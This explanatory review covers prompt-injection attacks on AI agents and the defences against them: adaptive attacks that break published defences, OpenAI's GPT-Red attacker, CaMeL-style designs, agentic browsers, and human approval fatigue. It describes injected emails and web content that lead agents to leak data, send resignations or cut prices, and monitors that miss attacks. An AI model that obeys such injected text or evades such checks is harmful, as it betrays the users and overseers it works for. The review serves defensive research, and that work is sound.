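In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and injections in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero against fixed lists of attacks or weak automated attacks.

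For each defence, the team chose the kind of attack it thought most likely to work. Some attacks followed gradients. In others, a language model learned from its successful attacks through reinforcement learning, or a search program kept the best prompts and had a model rewrite them. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

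| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Sets trusted text apart with special markers | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside content | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against known injections | Every case tested |
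| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the content distracts a second model from a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

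Fixed attacks from AgentDojo, the test environment CAISI also used, had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. Only the attacks differed between the two sets of figures.

These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues didn't test them all on the same benchmarks. The attackers also had generous resources, including access to each filter's confidence score when they attacked the filters. The team wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, and didn't measure the resources needed to break it. They still regard filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers.

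In a smaller comparison, people succeeded in every scenario, while the search program succeeded in 69% of them. Many participants' combined efforts were being compared with a single program, but the result still shows that resisting the program's attacks did not prove a system was secure.

The trained models failed much as earlier models did against altered images. Training on a fixed collection of attacks gave those earlier models little protection, and min-max adversarial training, which generates new attacks at every step, did better. Applying that method to injections requires an attacker that can keep producing new text.

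### OpenAI's repair cycle for its Atlas browser

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses a language model to search for injections that work against the agent in its Atlas browser. The model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the agent's actions and private reasoning. The attacking model then uses these to revise the injection. OpenAI hides the agent's reasoning from outsiders, which gives its own attacker an advantage over theirs.

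In one case, the attacking model wrote an email for a user's inbox. When the user asked the browser agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The attacking model had learned to cause long sequences of actions like this one, while most earlier automated attackers had tried to trigger a single tool call or elicit a particular phrase.

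After finding a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it, prioritizing the attacks that still succeed, and releases the new version. It released such an update to all Atlas users in December 2025. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. The company says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

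### How GPT-Red trains attackers and defenders together

In July 2026, OpenAI described a much larger version of this method. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model through self-play, in which the attacker and several defending models learn from the same contests. One round runs as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a set of files and a defender. The task might be to summarise a user's email.
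2. It picks the place where the attacker may write and a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address. It usually shows the attacker the user's latest message and the original text at that place.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It can often see everything the defender did, and it revises the draft until it is satisfied or runs out of time.
4. Automatic checks reject an attack that breaks the rules, and GPT-Red then gets no reward.
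5. The program inserts a valid attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. The program scores both sides and updates their weights.

GPT-Red earns a reward for achieving its goal within the rules, and the defender earns one for ignoring the injected instruction and finishing the user's task. A mail assistant that stopped working whenever it saw a suspicious email would therefore score badly, even if it never leaked anything.

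The rules limit GPT-Red to roughly what a real outsider could do. It may change one tool response or a few files that carry no special authority. For example, it can rewrite one search result, but it cannot alter the search tool or a file of the user's standing instructions. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or require the tool's usual format. If GPT-Red replaces an image, the new image must keep the facts that the user's task depends on. Without such rules, an attacker could win by writing where no outsider could, and the defender would learn nothing useful from those attacks.

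In early runs with a single defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow set of tricks. OpenAI therefore added more defenders with different weaknesses, so that GPT-Red had to probe each one. In an experiment with nine defenders, attacks made for one often failed against the others. Attackers also became too specialised when they trained against defenders that did not learn, beating those defenders but doing worse against unfamiliar ones.

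GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models. The team calls it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It had already used weaker versions of the attacker to train several earlier models, beginning with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the company's announcement.

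### GPT-Red's results

OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' injection competition and used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1 in them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-Red did better partly because it could test drafts of its attacks. GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained to attack, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could query the target first. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

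In the same scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 with the safeguards outside the model switched off. GPT-5.6 did worse on harder tests, resisting between 50% and 89% of the attacks in the sets OpenAI had held back. These sets were the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, one data set from each field, and every task in which an agent works on software. OpenAI also announced that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but that average includes GPT-Red's weak attempts.

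The improvement was largest for attacks in which outside text imitates the model's own reasoning, the kind of role confusion that Ye and colleagues studied. The share of these attacks that the model resisted rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI says the training did not make GPT-5.6 less capable or more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live system. Andon Labs, an AI company, had installed a vending machine in OpenAI's office with an agent that talked to customers, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used false information to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.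 The test shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on the real product, although the business was small and GPT-Red had an unusually good chance to practise.

OpenAI built GPT-Red, trained GPT-5.6 and ran nearly all of these tests. It keeps GPT-Red private for safety reasons, so nobody outside the company can repeat them. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, which may partly explain the model's low failure rate against them. The benchmark results that Schneier on Security reported support this explanation, since GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better on them than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's figures are good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red's attacks, but much weaker evidence that it resists attacks from other sources.

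### Larger collections of attacks and weaker defences

OpenAI's method rests on the assumption that a better attacker provides better training material. A study by He and colleagues tested part of that assumption with two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each program attacked two small models on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers saved every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

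The team then retrained each model on each collection in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other, called imitation here, taught the model to copy the actions it would have taken without the injection. The researchers tested the retrained models on 40 new tasks with three attacks not used in the training. The table shows the number of tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks worked.

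| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but only the first gap is large. The others amount to one or two tasks, and on Llama the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections). The experiment is good evidence that a bigger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but it is too small to show that a bigger one is usually worse.

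The researchers suspect that attack programs keep reusing a trick once it works. Both programs try to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy these measures by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words. The attacks used to train a model may therefore be thousands of versions of a few tricks.

PIPETTE, the team's alternative, has a language model describe how each successful injection works, and builds a list of techniques from the descriptions. The attacker then earns an extra reward:

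extra reward = success × (1 − how fully known techniques explain the attack)

Success is either 0 or 1, and the second quantity ranges from 0 to 1. Reworded copies of old attacks and new texts that fail both earn almost no extra reward.

Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the best defence in all four setups, losing between one and eight of the 40 tasks. But PIPETTE also gathered the most injections, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of variety and quantity. Nobody has compared the judging model's assessments of the techniques with human judgement, and the team doesn't claim that lack of variety is the only cause of the weaker defences.

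Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, which covered the study in November 2026, suggests that buyers ask vendors how many distinct techniques their tests covered. A count of successful attacks is not very informative by itself. Buyers should also ask how often the hardened agent completes its ordinary work. Imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut Llama's completion rate on harmless tasks from 40.2% to 15.5%, a drop few customers would accept.

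### Feedback on each part of an answer

Some of that lost work may come from the way training scores an agent. A common reward for resisting injections is

reward = user's task finished × (1 − injected task carried out)

where each quantity is 1 or 0. The mail assistant gets 0 if it leaks the lease, and also 0 if it ignores the injection but stops before finishing the summary. The score doesn't tell the training program which mistake to correct.

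Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, score every token of the answer separately. The model in training reads text with an injection and writes a response. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same text with the injection removed, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token:

feedback = log(probability from the frozen copy) − log(probability from the model in training)

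Suppose the model begins a tool call to send Ruth's lease, giving the call's first token a probability of 0.5, while the frozen copy gives it 0.001. The feedback is then log(0.001 ÷ 0.5), or about −6.2, and training makes the token much less likely. When the two copies give an ordinary word of the summary similar probabilities, the feedback is close to zero. The model can therefore unlearn the harmful part of a response and keep the rest.

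Peng and colleagues trained a separate PISmith attacker against each version of Qwen3.6-27B and allowed ten tries per example. The attacks succeeded 97.9% of the time against the original model, 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign, 61.2% after training with a single score per response, and 9.0% after SecOPD. The model's average score on seven tests of ordinary ability stayed at 88.1%. This is a more direct answer to *The Attacker Moves Second* than OpenAI's results because the researchers published the code and the model for others to attack.

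He and colleagues attacked SecOPD with a different search method and their 40 difficult tasks, and succeeded 30% of the time. The same attack succeeded on 5% of the tasks against their own complete system, which lets the model check whether each planned action serves the user's request and also uses feedback on single tokens. Across the three models they tested in this way, adaptive attacks succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time, and the models finished about as many harmless tasks as before.

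The same caution applies to those low figures, because the attacker was a small model with four billion parameters. It succeeded against Meta-SecAlign only 12.5% of the time, whereas Nasr and colleagues had reached 96%. Differences in tasks and models may explain some of that gap, but PIPETTE has clearly not yet been tested against an attacker as strong as those that broke the earlier defences. Such an attacker might do much better, as Kurakin and colleagues' stronger model did against Gemini 4 Argon.

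SecOPD also depends on software that marks in advance which text the model may obey. Peng and colleagues say SecOPD can't protect an agent that has to work this out from context. Ruth's assistant has to do so whenever she asks it to deal with requests in her mail, such as the landlord's request for the signed form.

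## Limiting what a misled system can do

Some injections will succeed, but designers can limit what a misled agent can do. The oldest rule for this is least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its job requires. The mail assistant needs to read Ruth's inbox and documents to answer a question about her lease, but it doesn't need to delete mail or open her tax folder. If the operator withholds those permissions, a stranger's instruction to do either will fail no matter what the model outputs.

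Ordinary access controls only partly limit what a misled system can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is allowed to take there. Ruth's login lets the assistant mail any file to anyone, because Ruth is allowed to do so. The operator has to set narrower limits for each task, such as read-only access when Ruth asks for a summary.

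Progent, a research system, restricts an agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it and nine other defences with injections that a language model revised after each try. On an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, five of the defences stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks, but of those five only Progent also stopped nearly all of the revised ones. PIGuard, a filter, stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the revised ones.

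Sandboxing confines the agent to an isolated environment with its own files and a restricted network connection. If a misled coding agent runs a malicious program there, the damage stays inside. But a sandbox doesn't control what passes through the channels it leaves open. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing email, where an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message.

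### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

To steal Ruth's lease through her assistant, a stranger needs the assistant to read the stranger's text, have access to the lease, and have some way to send it out. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on it. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

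- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's version because it also covers actions such as deleting a message.

The mail assistant has all three properties when it handles Ruth's request about the lease. The operator could remove any one of them:

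| Property removed | Change to the mail assistant | What Ruth loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from senders she has approved | Help with mail from anyone new |
| B | It cannot open her documents or earlier mail | The comparison with her contract |
| C | It sends mail only to approved addresses, or after she has checked the draft | Automatic replies to new people |

Removing C inconveniences her least, because she can approve the landlord's address once or read the reply before it goes out. The operator would also have to close less obvious channels, such as the externally hosted images that EchoLeak used.

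The rule applies to a single session, but text that a stranger plants in the system's memory can carry over into a later session, even one that reads no new mail. The operator should therefore treat such memories as untrusted input. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege, and warns that a design that follows it can still fail if users approve actions without checking them.

### Design patterns for agents

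*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to build agents on this principle, but the resulting agents cannot do arbitrary tasks.

In the most restrictive design, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot built this way could respond to a customer's question with a link to their latest order. Nothing in the order record could mislead the model, because it never reads the record. For the same reason, a mail assistant with this design couldn't summarise mail.

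In another, called plan-then-execute, the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. For Ruth's request, it would plan to find the landlord's latest message, fetch the lease and reply to the landlord. The software refuses any other call, so a hostile message can't add a step that mails the lease to a stranger. The message can still influence the reply's contents. If the sender is the attacker, hidden instructions might get the assistant to include private information in the reply, encoded in invisible characters.

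*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models. A privileged model has tools but sees only Ruth's request, while a quarantined model reads the mail but has no tools. Conventional software stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as "summary 1". The privileged model never reads the summary, but it can ask the software to show it to Ruth by that name.

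Designers can also restrict the form of the quarantined model's answer. Suppose an agent has to send invoices to the accounts department. The quarantined model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but can't pass an instruction to the model that writes the email. Longer answers leave more room for an attack. For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest passing on only a formal description of outside code, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubts that this is safe, because a name that short can still suggest a destructive command.

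Another pattern deals with hostile users. A car dealer's chatbot could turn a request for a quote into a database query, then remove the request from the context window, along with any demand for a huge discount, before the model writes its answer.

### CaMeL, step by step

The dual-LLM pattern has a gap. Suppose Ruth types "send Bob the file he asked for in his last email", and the assistant has to find Bob's address in an email. An injection can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, which the privileged model will use without seeing it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025) explains how this works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

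**The plan.** The privileged model reads Ruth's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. It has not seen any mail. In simplified form, the program is:

```
email   = latest_email(sender = "Bob")
name    = quarantined_model("Which file does Bob want?", email)
file    = find_document(name)
address = look_up_contact("Bob")
send_email(to = address, attachment = file)
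```

A special interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. The email is untrusted because it came from outside, and so is the file name, because the quarantined model took it from the email. The address is trusted because it came from Ruth's own contacts.

Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks the labels against a policy, such as a rule that an attachment may go only to someone who already has permission to read it.

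If Bob's email asks for a budget that Ruth shares with him, the interpreter sends it without interrupting her. A hidden instruction in the email to mail her lease to a stranger has no effect, because no line of the program does that. The injection could still make the quarantined model answer "lease" when asked for the file name, but Bob has no permission to read the lease, so the interpreter stops and can ask Ruth.

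A weaker rule that checked only whether Bob was a trusted recipient would have let the system send him the lease, and anyone who had taken over his account would then have it. CaMeL's protection therefore depends on the rules as well as the fixed program.

### CaMeL's scores on AgentDojo and other tests

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the test environment CAISI used. *SecureClaw* (June 2026), which presents a competing system, reported results from running CaMeL's published code on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%), compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

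By the rule of three, zero successes in 629 trials would normally put the attack success rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, and only for attacks like those tested. CaMeL's security also rests on its interpreter, which runs only the steps that the privileged model wrote into the program, however an attacker words an email.

The usefulness score is less certain. CaMeL's planner must know in advance what form a tool's output will take, so its results depend on how well testers describe the tools. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) added full tool descriptions and tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

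Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. If Bob's email says "the file I mentioned last week", the assistant has to look for an older message, but its program has no line for that. An ordinary agent would search again.

### Extensions to teams of agents and to screens

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the team to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both followed their programs. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's words and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

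Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into an instruction and separate data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacked tasks per model. The attack success rate averaged 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. A known flaw is that the interpreter can label a value as trusted when an untrusted condition determined it.

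Agents that work through screenshots are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out every contingency in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without protection, the protected system completed 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) when it had five attempts at each.

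An attacker can't add a branch to such a plan but may be able to make the agent take an existing one. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The agent's plan covered cookie notices, so it clicked the advertisement, which led to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues tried two extra checks, one against the page's underlying code and one by a second model, but neither stopped every version of the attack.

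In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) describe software that hides the screen from the planner except for areas that only the site's operator can change. A value from a hidden area reaches the planner only if it matches an expectation that the system derived from trusted sources without seeing the value. An attacker can make this comparison fail but can't pass a value of their own choice. On one benchmark with Qwen3.8-27B, the system completed 86.2% of tasks, while the design by Foerster and colleagues completed 18.5%. No attack succeeded. The user has to list trusted websites and contacts first, and the design doesn't cover an attacker who takes over one of those sites.

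### The same-origin policy and browser agents

Web browsers already have a structural limit of this kind, the same-origin policy. It applies even within one page: a news page may contain a frame, a window that shows an advertisement from another site, and neither can read the other. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested whether AI agents in seven browser products kept this separation. They built test pages and questioned the agents about them in January and February 2026. Unlike Trail of Bits, they name each product:

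| Agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in a special mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
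| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

The dangerous setups are those in which the agent can both read another site's frame and type. Roesner and Kohlbrenner got Atlas's agent mode to copy content from one site into a form that sent it to another. The attack worked in both directions between a page and a frame embedded in it, so a hostile advertisement could steal content from the page around it. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could also read passwords that appear on the screen as dots.

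In the basic injection test, the user told the agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas's agent mode complied, which is only weak evidence of what it would do if the user had asked just for a summary. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete injection attack. The other three agents that could read frames refused even though the user had told them to follow the page. The separation between sites in those three agents therefore depends on the model's training to refuse, whereas Firefox never gives its model the frame's text.

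Chat memory can carry false information between sites without any injection. If a user once asked for a summary of a fake bank site, the agent might later give the user that site's phone number as the real bank's. Roesner and Kohlbrenner saw several agents combine facts from different sites in one answer, though they did not stage this fraud.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend using separate agents for separate sites, recording where each piece of information came from, and reserving sensitive actions for people. Google already describes a Chrome feature that limits an agent to sites related to its task, though it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related. Complete separation would prevent some of the most useful work, such as copying a flat's address from a letting site into a map. For now, they advise people not to use agentic browsers.

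### Missing policies and altered answers

Someone has to write the rules that CaMeL's interpreter checks, which CaMeL's developers list as a limitation. Willison, after two decades in application security, says he still hasn't fully worked out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. An operator can supply default rules, but it doesn't know that Ruth's solicitor, unlike her cousin, may see her lease. Strict defaults would lead to constant approval prompts, which users soon stop reading.

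Vague requests cause a related problem. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user let the content determine the action, as Ruth does when she tells the assistant to deal with whatever her landlord wants. The planner can't write a program for a task described only in an email it isn't allowed to read. Seip and colleagues' system sends such requests back to the user for more detail.

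Some attacks need no forbidden action. Suppose the landlord's letter contains hidden instructions for any AI system to leave out the rent increase. Ruth asks for a summary, the quarantined model writes one without the increase, and the software displays it. The system has followed its plan, sent no data out, and broken no policy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar risk with drafts, where a misled quarantined model could add a request that Ruth's colleague approve something unsafe. CaMeL's labels would still mark the text as coming from an outside letter, and the interface could use them to show Ruth which message to check.

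## What users notice and approve

Many of these defences leave a final decision to the user. For example, CaMeL can prompt Ruth for approval before it sends a file, and Meta's Rule of Two may require her approval. Ruth is then part of the system's security. Whether she stops an attack depends on what her screen shows, what she infers from it and what she allows.

Suppose the assistant asks Ruth whether it may send a file called "lease reply" to her landlord. The approval prompt shows the file's name and the recipient, and both look right. It doesn't show what the file contains or which email led the assistant to write it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence for such a decision may lie several steps before the action in the prompt. Unless Ruth opens the file, she can judge only whether the request sounds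 plausible. If she has already answered 40 harmless prompts that day, she will probably click "allow".

### Approval rates in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve actions before it takes them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement from August, reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of plans, in which Claude sets out how it intends to do a piece of work.

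Anthropic suggests that many users click through approval prompts by reflex. This is usually called approval fatigue, a decline in attention as a user answers more prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

A 97% approval rate sounds careless, but a careful user could have one too, because most requests are harmless. Let h be the share of requests that are dangerous, a the share of harmless requests that the user approves, and c the catch rate, meaning the share of dangerous requests that the user stops. Then

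approval rate = (1 − h) × a + h × (1 − c)

A user's approval rate is a poor measure of whether they catch dangerous requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a user approves 97% of the harmless ones. The overall approval rate is 96.9% if the user catches every dangerous request and 97.0% if the user catches none. A reviewer who refused only the dangerous requests would approve 99.9%. The high rejection rate for plans doesn't show whether users catch dangerous requests either, since a user may reject a plan because they want the software built differently.

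In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 20 volunteers with a conventional approval prompt approved 91.7% of the harmless requests and 55.0% of the dangerous ones, a catch rate of 45%. Half of the requests were dangerous, so the overall approval rate was 73%. If only one in 1,000 had been dangerous, the same volunteers would have approved about 92% of all requests and still let through more than half of the dangerous ones.

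### One dangerous command among many prompts

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, checks each tool call.

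The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89.0%). Auto mode stopped 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline among testers, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point. If it didn't, testers who had answered 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for example by approving everything faster.

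It is also unclear how closely the testers resembled developers at work. They had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but people who know they are being evaluated may take more care. Their catch rate was far below the 45% in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where participants only had to judge requests and half of the requests were dangerous. Ordinary use is closer to Anthropic's test, because dangerous requests are rare and the user is busy with another task.

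Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the test to justify making auto mode the default. In the same announcement, it says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. The announcement doesn't give the test's false alarm rate, and a classifier that blocked nearly everything would also catch most dangerous commands. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions. It lets most work through, but that figure doesn't show how many blocks were justified.

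Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so risky work may be more common in manual mode. Even after Anthropic strengthened auto mode, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, designed to defeat it.

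These doubts mostly apply to auto mode's 89% figure. The finding about people is more certain, because their catch rate would have to be several times higher before anyone could rely on them.

### Automation complacency

Human-factors researchers studied this problem long before language models existed. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine less closely once it has proved reliable. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) trace the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, the person who used to do it becomes a supervisor and gets less of the practice needed to step in when the machine fails.

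Complacency can be reasonable given how long checking takes. Suppose Ruth needs ten seconds to check a prompt properly and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. Even if she never makes a mistake, she spends nearly three hours checking for each dangerous prompt she finds. People whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described a similar trade-off. They checked less when the stakes were low or they were in a hurry, and one stopped checking after the system had done well for a while.

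The team then asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a visible failure in two, and in the other two had a silent defect that passed the automatic tests. The researchers had told participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

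A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Programming skill helped, with catch rates of 17% for beginners and 57% for advanced programmers, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

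Researchers planted these defects as ordinary mistakes. An attacker can choose changes that users are likely to miss, so the detection rate in an attack may be below 39%.

The evidence linking trust to less checking is mixed. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of frequent chatbot users, found no detectable relation between how much they trusted the system and how often they said they checked its answers. The sample was largely young people and students, and people may overstate how much they check.

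### Watching an agent on the screen

Some products let users watch an agent work and interrupt it. Two papers from the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction examined this kind of supervision.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied manipulative interface designs, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a browser, doing eight more. Participants could pause a recording, or skip it if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

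In the paper's detailed results, people avoided ten of the 16 manipulative designs more often when they supervised the agent and two less often, while avoidance of the other four stayed at 100%. The paper nevertheless describes supervision as an improvement for 14 designs. Much of the improvement may have come from Operator itself. Without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The table shows how often people avoided those five.

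| Manipulative design | Working alone | Watching Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |

Each rate comes from only about 11 people. Even so, on three of the five designs where the agent left the decision to the user, users avoided the manipulation half the time or less.

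Supervisors often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, without recognising the manipulation. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which a supervisor follows the agent's actions and overlooks the rest of the page. Several people looked only at the product the agent had picked. Participants could also skip a recording without consequence, whereas a real user who stops the agent has to finish the job some other way.

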